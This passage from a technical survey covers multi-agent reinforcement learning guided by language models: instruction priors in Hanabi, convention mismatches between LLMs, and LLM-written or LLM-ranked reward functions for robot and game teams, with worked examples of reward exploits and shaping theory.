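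Hu and Sadigh gave Bob's language model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". In all ten training runs, Bob learned to take the ball that Alice named and to quit when she repeated a number. Bob learned when to quit from reward, because GPT-J's prompt contained only Alice's latest number. Quitting scores 1 point more than taking a −1 ball, so with λ = 0.25 the prior would have had to make taking the ball more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as quitting to outweigh that difference.

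### Hanabi with and without the instruction

Hu and Sadigh then used Hanabi, where two players try to play up to 25 cards in the right order. Experienced players often use colour hints to mean "play this card" and number hints to mean "save this card", but the reverse works equally well. Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention and trained a separate set of agents with each instruction.

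They asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make each possible reply to each possible last move by its partner. They stored the answers before training, and spent about $200 on language models over the whole project. The prompts included neither the rules of the game nor the rest of the cards, so the answers could only be a rough guide.

The resulting nudge was very small. In instructQ, a reply that GPT-3.5 approved began with a 0.15-point advantage over one it rejected. Hu and Sadigh halved λ at regular intervals, so the advantage was below 0.01 by the last stage of training. It probably helped that they started from a trained policy that had no conventions and already used both kinds of hint about equally.

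Even so, the agents adopted the instructed convention and played about as well as before. When paired with copies of themselves, the colour and number versions averaged 23.8 and 23.9 points, against 24.0 for ordinary Q-learning. Adding the prior to an already trained Q-learning agent was much less useful, apparently because agents need the prior while they are still learning. It lowered the agent's score with copies of itself and raised its score with instructed partners by only about 0.2 points.

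Ten people then played one game with each of three partners.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| InstructQ agent, person had not seen the instruction | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| InstructQ agent, person had read the instruction | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

A pair that makes three wrong plays loses the game and scores 0. Without the lost games, the averages are 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. Knowing the convention therefore helped mainly by preventing the misunderstandings that end a game early.

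Training on an instruction did not make the agents easier to play with for people who hadn't read it. People benefited from having a short sentence that described their partner accurately. Hu and Sadigh did not give anyone a written description of the Q-learning agent, which mixed colour and number hints. Doing so would show how much people gain from any description and how much from a partner whose habits are simple enough to describe.

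### Why the instruction should come from outside

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that different language models choose different conventions when left to choose for themselves, and that some make no consistent choice.

In the game Cat & Dog, one player sees either a cat or a dog and can signal to a partner with a light without losing points. The player can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that the partner sees the animal too. The partner earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both work if the players share the same convention. Players who choose a convention independently will match half the time and average 0 points, so they do better to remove the wall and score a guaranteed 5.

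Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat. In one game, its partner GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, and each model had reasoned that its own interpretation was the usual one. When GPT-5.2 was told that it was playing with an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned the light on whatever the animal was, so the light carried no information about the animal.

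Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed it more often when they reasoned for longer. If two laboratories trained their robots on uninstructed priors, the teams might well learn to keep to opposite sides of the corridor.

### A written program as a guide to conventions

Chirra and colleagues combine the two kinds of prior. Starting with one of their Hanabi programs written to follow human conventions, they train a neural network by letting it play with copies of itself, and add a loss that encourages it to choose the program's action:

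L = L_self-play − λ E[ log π(a_code | h) ]

λ stays at 0.2 throughout. Suppose that, in a single decision, the program's action is worse than the best one by Δ, and the network chooses it with probability x. Maximising −Δx + λ log x gives x = λ / Δ, or 1 if Δ is smaller than λ. The network would therefore copy a mistake 20% of the time if it loses 1 point, and always if it loses 0.1. Real training scales these quantities differently, but the pattern suits conventions, because the network follows the program when two actions are about equally good and mostly follows the reward when one is much better.

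The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi for a network trained without guidance, a program written by GPT-6 Astra, and a network guided by that program.

| Player | With a copy of itself | With a bot that follows the conventions | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without guidance | 24.5 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Program | 21.5 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Guided network | 24.3 | 22.0 | 21.8 |

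The guided network was nearly as skilled as one trained the ordinary way, and it worked better with both kinds of partner than the program it had imitated did. The convention-following bot scored higher with the guided network than with a copy of itself. The network seems to have learned what the hints meant from the program and gained the skill that the program lacked through practice.

A manoeuvre called the finesse offers more direct evidence. One player hints at a card that isn't playable yet, the next player works out that they must hold the missing card and plays it, and the hinted player then plays theirs. Chirra and colleagues counted how often three-player teams completed a finesse when one was available. Unguided networks never did, while teams running Astra's programs did so 32% of the time, guided networks 45% and the convention-following bot 48%.

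The advantage did not extend to larger groups. With three players, the guided network scored 22.9 with the bot and the program scored 22.7. With five, the network scored 20.0 and the program 20.9, but the network remained better with its own copies. Practice with copies may have drawn the larger teams away from the shared conventions, as reward training drew Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers away from ordinary English. A larger λ might prevent this, though with some loss of skill.

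### From named actions to movement

Card games suit this approach because every move has a name. Hu and Sadigh note that a language model can't easily give a probability for the joint angles of a robot arm. Later work on single agents has used similar tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) uses a language model to narrow the set of actions that Q-learning considers, and also tests a KL penalty like the one in instructPPO. According to *LaGO* (2026), such methods still work only with actions expressed as text or divided into coarse steps. The force-based program in LLM-aided MARL avoids this limit by computing numerical outputs directly.

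*A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues, 2026) combines named actions with numbers. Each of three simulated robots has its own language model, which recommends one of five actions, such as "turn only" or "forward", for each of four situations. The situations differ in whether the goal is near or far and whether the robot is facing it. The model also sets five numbers used to convert an action into movement, including the step length and the largest turn.

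A small Q-network on each robot receives the recommendation as part of its input and makes the final choice at every step. Unlike a penalty in the loss, this input does not by itself push the network to follow the recommendation. The language models revise their policies only between rounds, after reading a shared summary of how all three robots performed.

Over 30 rounds, the robots reached the goal in all 90 attempts, with a median time of 42 steps. This was 25% to 39% lower than with the three other versions of the system that Dong and colleagues tested. They present these figures as descriptive because the same three robots repeated the same journeys in one fixed scene. Each robot only had to reach the goal, so the experiment is better evidence about advice to individual robots than about teamwork.

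## Reward functions written as code for a team

Even when agents have a prior policy, the reward determines most of what they learn. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write their all-or-nothing reward for shape assembly before training began. Other systems train agents on the first reward program, then show the language model the results so that it can write a better one.

### Writing, training and revising

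*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this loop for single robots. A person supplies a task description, the simulator's code and a fitness function F, which scores a trained policy, for example by its success rate. The loop then has four steps:

1. The language model writes several reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy with each program and scores the policy with F.
3. The language model receives the best program, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training.
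4. The language model writes a new set of programs, and the loop repeats.

Eureka finally keeps the program with the highest score from any round. Su, Sun and Yu report in *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human specialists on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

The loop uses two kinds of score. The reward R guides the robot at every step of training, while F only judges the finished policy. Training directly on F rarely works, because a robot that starts with random movements almost never succeeds and so gets no hint of what to improve. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, write the search as

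R* = argmax F(A(R))

where A is the learning algorithm, which turns a reward into a policy. Nobody can calculate F(A(R)) from the code of R, so each candidate costs a full training run. For robot control, one run can take hours and a whole search hundreds of hours.

Li, Tan and Wang also measured how much of that work one common type of search wastes. Across seven tasks for a pair of robot hands, 77% of the search's 684 candidate programs neither beat the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, lets the language model search the full record of scores, training curves and error messages before it writes the next programs. On ten two-handed tasks, ARBO's average success rate was 29.9% higher than the average of the methods they compared it with.

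### Why teams are harder to reward

Bonuses for intermediate steps help a single robot learn a task in which success is rare. But in a team, a bonus that one agent can earn alone may outweigh a larger reward that requires two agents.

Suppose two robots must move a heavy table, and some small boxes are nearby. Each robot earns 4 points if both lift the table. To encourage them to pick things up, the reward program also gives 3 points to a robot that takes a box. In each cell below, the first number is the robot's score and the second is its partner's.

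| | Partner lifts the table | Partner takes a box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lifts the table | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Robot takes a box | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner lifts with probability p, lifting earns the robot 4p on average and taking a box earns 3. Lifting is better only if p is above 3/4. Early in training the partner might lift half the time, so lifting earns 2 on average and both robots learn to take boxes. Each then earns 3 points per run, and the table never moves. A single robot strong enough to lift the table would not have this problem, because lifting would always earn it 4 points.

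If the robots split all their points equally, lifting earns 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and taking a box earns 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so lifting is better whenever p is above 3/8. With p at one half, both robots learn to lift. Splitting the points changes who receives them but leaves the total in every cell the same.

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in a simulation where an agent that has opened its door must drop the key so that another agent can use it. When the researchers kept only the individual reward, collective success disappeared, although the agents collected a larger share of the available reward.

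### Splitting the task into lessons

CRAFT, by Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025), adds a curriculum to the loop. GPT-4o drafts three sequences of subtasks and merges them into a single sequence of at most five subtasks. It writes a reward program for each subtask, and the team trains with that program before moving to the next one. A second model, o4-mini, uses snapshots and position data from a test run to judge whether the team has succeeded. If it hasn't, o4-mini uses graphs of each reward term to suggest changes, and GPT-4o revises the program up to three times.

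In one task, two robot arms have to grasp a pot by its handles and lift it without tipping it. One subtask required them to raise the pot 5 cm, but they never got it that high. The image-reading model's output attributed this to a lift term that was too weak relative to the balance term. The first reward program multiplied the square of the pot's height by 80 and gave balance a weight of 2. The revised program used the height itself, multiplied it by 200, and cut the balance weight to 1, after which the arms completed the subtask.

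Assuming that the program measured height in metres and the balance term was 1 for a level pot, this helped because it raised the reward for small lifts. Under the first program, a pot standing on the table earned 2 points for balance. Raising it 5 cm added only 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 points, and the first centimetre added 0.008, so the arms gained almost nothing by lifting the pot and could lose balance points if it tilted. Under the revised program, the first centimetre added 2 points and the full 5 cm added 10.

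Choi and colleagues tested CRAFT on this task and two tasks for pairs of four-legged robots. In Gate, the robots have to pass through a narrow opening without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot balances the board while the other climbs it to a platform. All methods used MAPPO, a common actor-critic method for teams. Choi and colleagues ran each method five times, tested every trained policy from 100 starting positions and averaged the best three runs. These are the success rates in percent:

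| Reward | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |
| Eureka | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| Curriculum without revisions (CurricuLLM) | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| CRAFT's final rewards without a curriculum | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Simulator's own reward | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Leaving out the two worst runs makes every method that sometimes fails look better. One of CRAFT's five Lift runs never succeeded, so its average over all five was between 57% and 76%, which is still higher than Eureka's five-run average of 29%. Eureka also searched less than its designers intended, with 9 training runs instead of 80, because Choi and colleagues matched its budget to CRAFT's.

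The fourth row suggests that the order of the lessons mattered at least as much as the final reward. A team trained from the start on CRAFT's final reward lifted the pot 8% of the time. The arms needed to learn to grasp the handles before a reward for lifting helped much.

In 35 test runs of the final tasks, the image-reading model never mistook a failure for a success, but it rejected 5 of the 12 real successes. A false rejection leads to more training, whereas a false approval would move an unprepared team on to the next lesson. Choi and colleagues found that the model relied more on the position data than on the images.

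Choi and colleagues also transferred the Gate policy, without further training, to two real robots of different models. The pair succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, with a motion-capture system supplying both robots' positions. They did not try the pot-lifting policy on real arms.

### Team and individual terms

CRAFT writes one reward for the whole team. *ReMAC* (2025) instead evolves a population of reward programs from both the team's and the individual agents' perspectives. It uses these programs to train agents on ManiCraft, a new set of simulated tasks in which robots handle objects together. It reports better results than with rewards designed by human experts.

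Wei and colleagues, whose language model also wrote extra observations for agents, give a simple formula for combining the two levels:

Rᵢ = αᵢ R_local + (1 − αᵢ) R_global

In the table-lifting example, let R_local be the robot's own points and R_global the pair's average. Lifting is then better when p is above 3(1 + α)/8. If p is 1/2, the robots learn to lift only when α is below 1/3. Setting α to zero isn't always best, because a fully shared reward makes credit assignment harder.

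The effect of a generated reward also depends on the learning algorithm. Before any revision, the generated reward raised landmark coverage by 33% with MAPPO but lowered it with VDN, which already divides the team's value among agents. In a second task, VDN improved by 35% and QMIX did not.

### Reward without a meal

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) found a team that collected plenty of reward but failed its task completely. People wrote that reward as part of the cooking simulator Overcooked, but a language model could easily write one with the same flaw.

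In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates two chefs. One has the ingredients and has to pass them to the other, who cooks. The team earns 20 points for delivering a soup with three onions and nothing for any other soup. To guide learning, the simulator also gives a chef 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. However, it allows cooking to start with one onion, and it awards the 5 points whether or not anyone ordered the soup.

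A one-onion soup earns the cook 3 points for the onion and 5 for the pickup, or 8 in total. A correct three-onion soup earns the cook 9 points for the onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 as half of the delivery reward, or 24 in total. Both give 8 points per onion, but the cook gets the points for a one-onion soup sooner, because earning all 24 requires waiting for three onions and then delivering the soup. The supplier earns nothing for passing onions in either case.

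In 150 test runs, teams trained on this reward delivered 407 soups. None was a valid order, and 386 contained a single onion.

Urgun and Gungor built a diagnostic module that measures such incentives directly. It takes a recorded moment from a game and replays it twice in the simulator, once with the chef using the pot and once with the chef standing still. The difference in the chef's reward is

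d = r(act) − r(stay)

The original reward gave +5 for picking up a worthless soup. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reads measurements and training records and revises the reward program.

Its first revision penalised invalid soups, which ended the exploit, but the chefs then delivered nothing. Another revision rewarded both chefs when an ingredient went into the pot, and the team's score rose to 110.7 in the run used for development. The final version also rewarded the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup, and the team scored 128.7.

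A further test confirmed that the supplier's share was essential. The final reward gave the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 for each useful ingredient placed. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 points to the cook and left everything else unchanged, the average score fell from about 68 to 0.4, because the supplier stopped passing onions. As in the table-lifting example, both versions gave the team the same total reward for each ingredient and differed only in which agent received it. The split matters only for learning methods that keep a separate reward for each agent, because the two versions are equivalent for a method that trains on the team's total.

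### What the measurements added

Urgun and Gungor compared five rewards on three tasks. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef has a complete kitchen, but the two chefs share pots. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents must reach the same food before they can load it. Each language-model search could use as much training as six full runs of 409,600 steps. Urgun and Gungor then trained new teams on each final reward with five new random seeds. The kitchen columns show average scores, and the last column shows how often the agents collected all the food.

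| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0% |
| Written by people, with bonuses shared | 65.6 | 194.8 | 43.3% |
| Eureka-style loop | 65.1 | 345.3 | 60.0% |
| Language-model agent without measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 52.7% |
| Language-model agent with measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 75.3% |

The agents in the last two rows could inspect files, run calculations and try short training runs. They give the clearest comparison because they differed only in whether they had the measurements and the instructions for using them. In Asymmetric Advantages their results differed little because the agent without measurements also discovered the problem with invalid soups.

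The lead over the reward written by people is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference in Forced Coordination of −8.8 to 50.3 points. After twice as much training, the Eureka-style reward reached 163.1 points, close to the 168.0 of the reward designed with measurements, so part of the benefit was faster learning. The winning program also averaged 87.2 with new seeds, compared with the 128.7 that contributed to its selection. Picking the best of several programs on one seed tends to favour a lucky run.

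Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between searches. They also designed the measurements separately for each task. For example, someone had to understand the recipe to label invalid soups as events that a good reward should discourage. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can repair a reward when people tell it what kinds of fault to look for.

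### One reward for related tasks

In the follow-up *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) removed the fixed list of faults and asked GPT-6.1 Sol for a reward that would work in more than one scenario. The model could read the simulator's code and the records of earlier training, and write its own programs to analyse them. It developed one reward for a group of three related scenarios. Urgun then froze the reward code and used it to train new teams in two scenarios that the model had not seen. Only the reward carried over, and each new team started with random behaviour.

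Each search produced six programs and could run up to 12 trial training runs besides the 18 needed to test every program in every scenario. A run lasted about 5 million steps. A fixed formula chose the winner by averaging its improvement over the simulator's default reward:

S = average of (J − J_default) / max(|J_default|, 1)

where J is the team's score on the task itself. A rise from 100 to 150 points counts as 0.5, and so does a rise in win rate from 0.3 to 0.8.

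For the main comparison, Urgun used SMAX, a set of simulated battles modelled on StarCraft. One control received standard training reports in place of free access to the records, and another followed Eureka's method of refining the best program. These are the win rates in the two new scenarios, averaged over ten seeds:

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | Random teams of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
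| Simulator's default | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Eureka-style loop | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Standard reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% |

With ten seeds, the difference between these particular programs is fairly clear, but each program came from a single search. GARDEN also made 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for each control, and read more than four times as much text. Its advantage could come from the freedom to choose evidence, the extra reasoning or both. Urgun had looked at one of the two new battle scenarios in pilot experiments, but the language model had not seen it.

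In Overcooked, GARDEN's reward raised scores by 58.2% and 52.5% over the default in two new kitchens, one of which was Forced Coordination, the kitchen with the dividing counter. Urgun kept the default bonuses constant throughout training. The software's usual settings for Overcooked fade them out, so a baseline trained with those settings might have scored differently.

In one development case, an individual incentive got in the way of a team. An early reward for a battle of five marines against six penalised each marine for its own losses, and the team won 22 of 256 test battles. After examining combat records and missed chances to fire, GPT-6.1 Sol removed the individual penalties and kept a shared reward for preserving the team. The next team won 238. The model also revised the terms for attacking, evading and finishing the battle, so removing the individual penalties may not explain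 the whole improvement.

### Changing the reward during training

The reward that best guides an untrained team may not suit one that already works well. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) therefore lets a language model adjust the reward partway through training. The model can set the strength and relative weights of six terms that people designed for the foraging task, such as exploring the map, approaching food and getting ready to load it together, but it can't write new terms.

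Those terms combine into a potential Φ, a number that estimates how promising a situation is. The bonus at each step depends on how the potential changes:

bonus = β(γΦ(next) − Φ(now))

This form guards against a common exploit in which a robot collects reward by repeatedly doing and undoing the same step. Suppose Φ is 1 while a robot holds a screw and 0 otherwise, and β and γ are both 1. The robot earns 1 point for picking up the screw and loses 1 for dropping it, so it gains nothing by repeating the two. Standard potential-based shaping also leaves the best policies for the original task unchanged. Wu and colleagues don't assume this guarantee for their version, because its potential can also depend on a record of earlier events.

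At two points in training, one language model identifies what the team is doing badly and another proposes new weights. The system makes seven copies of the team and briefly trains six with proposed changes and one without. Under a fixed rule, it adopts a change only if the copy trained with it does better on the original task than the copy trained without changes. In one run, the system accepted a change at the first point and rejected all six at the second.

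Wu and colleagues tested this on five foraging maps with two learning algorithms, which gives ten comparisons. In seven of them every method eventually reached a perfect score, so only the speed of learning could differ. The strongest result came from the largest map, where three agents trained with MAPPO gathered four pieces of food:

| Reward | Best score | Average score during training |
|---|---|---|
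| Task reward only | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Fixed weights chosen without a language model | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Fixed weights chosen by one language model | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| LLM-ALSO | 0.98 | 0.72 |

With QMIX on the same map, LLM-ALSO raised the team's best score from 0.05 with the task reward alone to 0.10.

These scores track only the winning copies and don't count the steps used to train the others. On the largest map, the diagnostic run, initial search and trial copies took about 22 million steps in total, while the reported run lasted 10 million. The method with weights from one language model is the fairer comparison because it had the same initial search, but it had no trial copies later. Giving it the same extra training would show how much of the gain came from changing the reward at the right time.

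### Whether reward engineering is ending

Su and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards for teams are becoming obsolete. A person would state an objective in ordinary language, and a language model would write the reward code and revise it as the agents learned. They expect such objectives to adapt easily to new settings, since "minimise collisions" means much the same for 2 robots as for 20.

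The January 2026 paper drew most of its evidence from single agents and acknowledged that direct demonstrations with teams were limited. It proposed five experiments but did not run them, including one that would compare rewards from language models with rewards from experts on difficult team tasks. The later results from Overcooked and SMAX partly answer how the two compare, since the generated rewards usually beat the simulators' default rewards. But a default reward may be much weaker than one an expert could write with the same number of trial runs.

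The working systems also leave a good deal to people:

| System | What the language model produces | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward programs | Simulator code and a fitness function |
| CRAFT | Subtasks, rewards and verdicts on success | State variables, helper functions and an example reward |
| Urgun and Gungor's method | Revisions to a reward | A starting reward, fault measurements and a selection rule |
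| GARDEN | Reward programs and analyses | Practice scenarios, a task score and a selection rule |
| LLM-ALSO | Strength and weights of reward terms | The terms themselves and a rule for accepting changes |

CRAFT's language model had more than a sentence to start from when it wrote the reward for the pot task. It was given an example reward that already had separate terms for reaching, aligning, grasping and lifting. The language model still added a great deal, since using the example reward on its own gave a success rate of only 9%.

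The measure of success is the hardest of these contributions to do without, because the search does not optimize for anything the measure leaves out. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, staying in contact and pushing it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot kicked or threw the package to the target instead. A measure that checked only where the package ended up would count this as a success. In CRAFT's pot-lifting task, policies trained with Eureka's rewards also twisted the arms around the pot in ways that would be hard to reproduce on real robots.

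Lee and colleagues use a model to score recordings against each part of the instruction, which catches some of these failures. Someone still has to write an instruction that includes everything that matters. Su and colleagues acknowledge that language can be ambiguous, since "cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping.

They predict that in the near future, language models will draft rewards and engineers will refine them. In Eureka and GARDEN, the language model already does much of the refining, using results from training runs, while people decide what counts as success.

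## Rewards for each agent learned from a language model's rankings

Urgun and Gungor's kitchen team succeeded only when the supplier received its own share of the reward. A reward program can set such shares if someone can list the useful actions. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model take each agent's point of view and judge whether that agent's latest action helped the team. A small network learns from these judgements and then rewards each agent separately during training.

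### When one robot does the work

Suppose two robots have to press two switches to open a door, and both receive 1 point whenever either of them presses one. In the first run, robot A presses a switch while robot B drives into a corner. REINFORCE then makes both robots' behaviour more likely, including B's drive into the corner. In the next run, A presses the same switch while B gets halfway to the other one. B again receives 1 point, so it gets the same reward for the useful trip as for the useless one.

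B may eventually press its switch by chance and learn from that. But A may learn to press both switches before that happens. B then earns full points for doing nothing, and the door opens later than it should. VDN and QMIX also have little to learn from when rewards are rare.

### Ranking states from each agent's point of view

Lin and colleagues sample pairs of consecutive states from a simulator. They describe each pair in words, labelling one agent "ego" and the others "teammate", and ask the language model which state is better given what the ego agent did. The prompt also gives the team's goal and the main steps toward it.

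A single ranking for the whole team would often be ambiguous. If A moves toward its switch and B moves away from the other switch, the new state is better in one respect and worse in another. With a separate ranking for each agent, the language model can rank the new state higher for A and the old state higher for B.

The prompt tells the language model to assume that the teammate will act in the team's best interest. Otherwise, two robots that each react to the other's last move could keep changing which switch each one takes. If one agent's work depends on another's, the prompt describes the dependency, for example which pile of rubble blocks the way to which victim.

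### Turning rankings into scores

A network σ gives every state a score from the ego agent's point of view. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer scores from comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that state a ranks above state b:

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[σ(a) − σ(b)]))

If c is the fraction of the language model's answers that prefer a, the loss for the pair is

−c log P(a ≻ b) − (1 − c) log P(b ≻ a)

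and training lowers its average over all pairs. Suppose σ(a) is 2 and σ(b) is 1, so P(a ≻ b) is 0.73. If the language model preferred a, the loss is 0.31. If it preferred b, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores toward the opposite order.

Asking the same question several times makes the size of the gap between two scores meaningful. If three of four answers prefer a, the loss for that pair is lowest when σ(a) exceeds the other score by log 3, or about 1.10. If the answers split evenly, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

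Each agent's reward is the change in its score:

rᵢ = σᵢ(new state) − σᵢ(old state)

An agent that stands still receives a reward of 0. When the language model's rankings don't clearly favor either of two states, their scores end up close together and the reward is near zero, so the agent gets little guidance rather than misleading guidance. Agents with the same role can share one scoring network, because the labels "ego" and "teammate" distinguish their points of view.

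### Why the added rewards cancel

This reward resembles potential-based shaping, which LLM-ALSO also uses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. Here is a run of three steps with γ = 0.9, in which the potential goes from 2 to 5 to 4 and is 0 at the end:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | F | F after discounting |
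|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4 | 0.9 × −1.4 = −1.26 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4.0 | 0.81 × −4 = −3.24 |

The last column adds up to −2, which is minus the starting potential. In symbols, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Since Φ(s₃) is 0, the bonuses along any other route from the same start to the end also sum to −2. The agent can learn sooner from the bonuses whether a step was good, but they can't make a worse route score higher overall than a better one.

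### When shaping leaves the best policies unchanged

For a single agent, shaping is certain to leave the best policies unchanged under these conditions:

- The bonus adds to the original reward and does not replace it.
- The bonus has exactly the form above, with the same γ that the learning algorithm uses.
- The potential is zero in every state that ends a run.

*SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that the potential may also change during training, provided that the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent is in that state.

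With several agents, the corresponding result concerns Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved that shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential. It also proved that any other bonus based on the old and new states may change the equilibria of some games. If all agents share the same original reward, the best joint policy also stays best, because shaping changes each agent's return only by a constant.

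The result does not determine which equilibrium a team will learn. In the table-lifting example, "both lift" and "both take boxes" are equilibria. Shaping preserves the bad one along with the good one, and can lead the team to learn either.

Lin and colleagues' reward does not meet the conditions for this guarantee, because it leaves out γ and does not set the scores of final states to zero. The missing γ may matter little in practice. In *SAT-MARL*, agents learned with γ = 0.95 from bonuses calculated with γ = 1, and the mismatch had a negligible effect in the scenario where it was tested.

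Giving an agent zero reward for standing still is a larger departure. Suppose a teammate clears some rubble while the ego agent waits, and the ego agent's score rises from 1 to 3. The ego agent receives 0 instead of 2, which makes sense for credit assignment because it did nothing to earn the rise. But the rewards along the path no longer add up to the final score minus the starting score, and their total depends on which agent moved when.

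The learned reward also appears to replace the team's reward. A related master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025), describes training policies on the learned rewards and does not mention adding the team's reward. If so, exact shaping would give every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agents would have nothing to learn. The method works because final states can have high scores, so what the agents learn depends on whether the rankings are right.

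A weaker condition might suit learned rewards better. According to *ARMS* (2026), the equilibria of a deterministic game stay the same if each agent's new reward ranks whole runs in the same order as its old one. Lin and colleagues' rankings compare single steps, so the rewards learned from them are not guaranteed to rank whole runs correctly.

### Results on three team tasks

Lin and colleagues tested their method, LCA, on three tasks without communication. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to open a door, and at least one agent must then reach a target behind it. In Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims while the other clears rubble, some of which blocks the way to a victim. In Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to roll a ball from right to left.

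The baselines were QMIX, VDN and MAPPO with the team reward, and MAPPO with an extra point for an agent that completed a step itself. Pistonball had no version with individual points. Lin and colleagues got rankings from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B and a handwritten rule. They trained each team three times, with one answer per pair of states.

| Task | Pairs ranked | Training steps | Result with LCA |
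|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Switch | 4,400 | 250,000 | Best possible return with GPT-4o and the human rule; slower learning with Llama 70B; no useful policy with Llama 8B |
| Victim-Rubble | 2,000 per agent | 210,000 | Best possible return with all four |
| Pistonball | 1,000 | 18,000 | Best policy learned quickly with both Llamas and the human rule; slightly slower learning with GPT-4o |

LCA learned faster than the baselines in most of these comparisons. Lin notes that QMIX and VDN learned much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, but the comparison had ended by then. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how fast each method learns than about the best policy it can reach.

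The human-written rule did about as well as GPT-4o in Two-Switch, which suggests that the gain comes from frequent, separate rewards and that the language model mainly saves someone from writing the rule. GPT-4o did slightly better in Victim-Rubble, where the human-written rule always sent the clearing agent to the rubble that blocked a passage, even when the agent was already beside another pile and could have cleared that first.

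Lin also plotted the rewards from one Victim-Rubble run. The healing agent gained points for turning toward the right victim as well as for reaching one. It lost points when its teammate made progress and it did nothing notable. Lin sees this penalty as a guard against lazy agents, though it could also discourage an agent from waiting when it should.

### Ranking errors and repeated questions

Lin and colleagues did not measure how often the language models ranked states correctly in the team tasks. The thesis reports this accuracy for a single agent that must reach a target through zero, one or two locked doors. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of 1,000 pairs that the language model ranked correctly, and the second is the percentage that the fitted scores ordered correctly.

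| Locked doors | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 → 77 | 76 → 89 | 93 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| One | 54 → 55 | 65 → 74 | 89 → 97 | 98 → 98 |
| Two | 58 → 66 | 60 → 66 | 90 → 96 | 99 → 99 |

The scores were usually more accurate than the rankings behind them, probably because the network fits many similar pairs at once and correct answers outweigh scattered mistakes. But with one answer per pair, agents trained on rankings from the weaker models, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B, still failed whenever there was a locked door.

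To test the effect of repeating questions, Lin took correct rankings for the two-door task and reversed some of them at random. When only 60% were correct, agents trained on one answer per pair got almost no return, while those trained on ten came close to the best possible return. In Two-Switch, agents trained on four answers per pair at 80% accuracy reached the best possible return.

Asking the model to rank each pair several times makes misleading rewards less common. If each answer is independently right 80% of the time, a single answer misleads the agent on 20% of pairs. With four answers, the majority is right on 82% of pairs and wrong on only 3%. The other 15% are ties, which produce rewards near zero.

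However, real language models don't make independent mistakes. A model that misunderstands a task may give the same wrong answer every time, and the network will then learn a wrong reward with high confidence. Lin asked the models to compare a simulated hopping robot's speed in two states. Rewards based on the weaker models' answers encouraged the robot to go ever faster instead of just moving forward, and it isn't clear that asking again would fix this.

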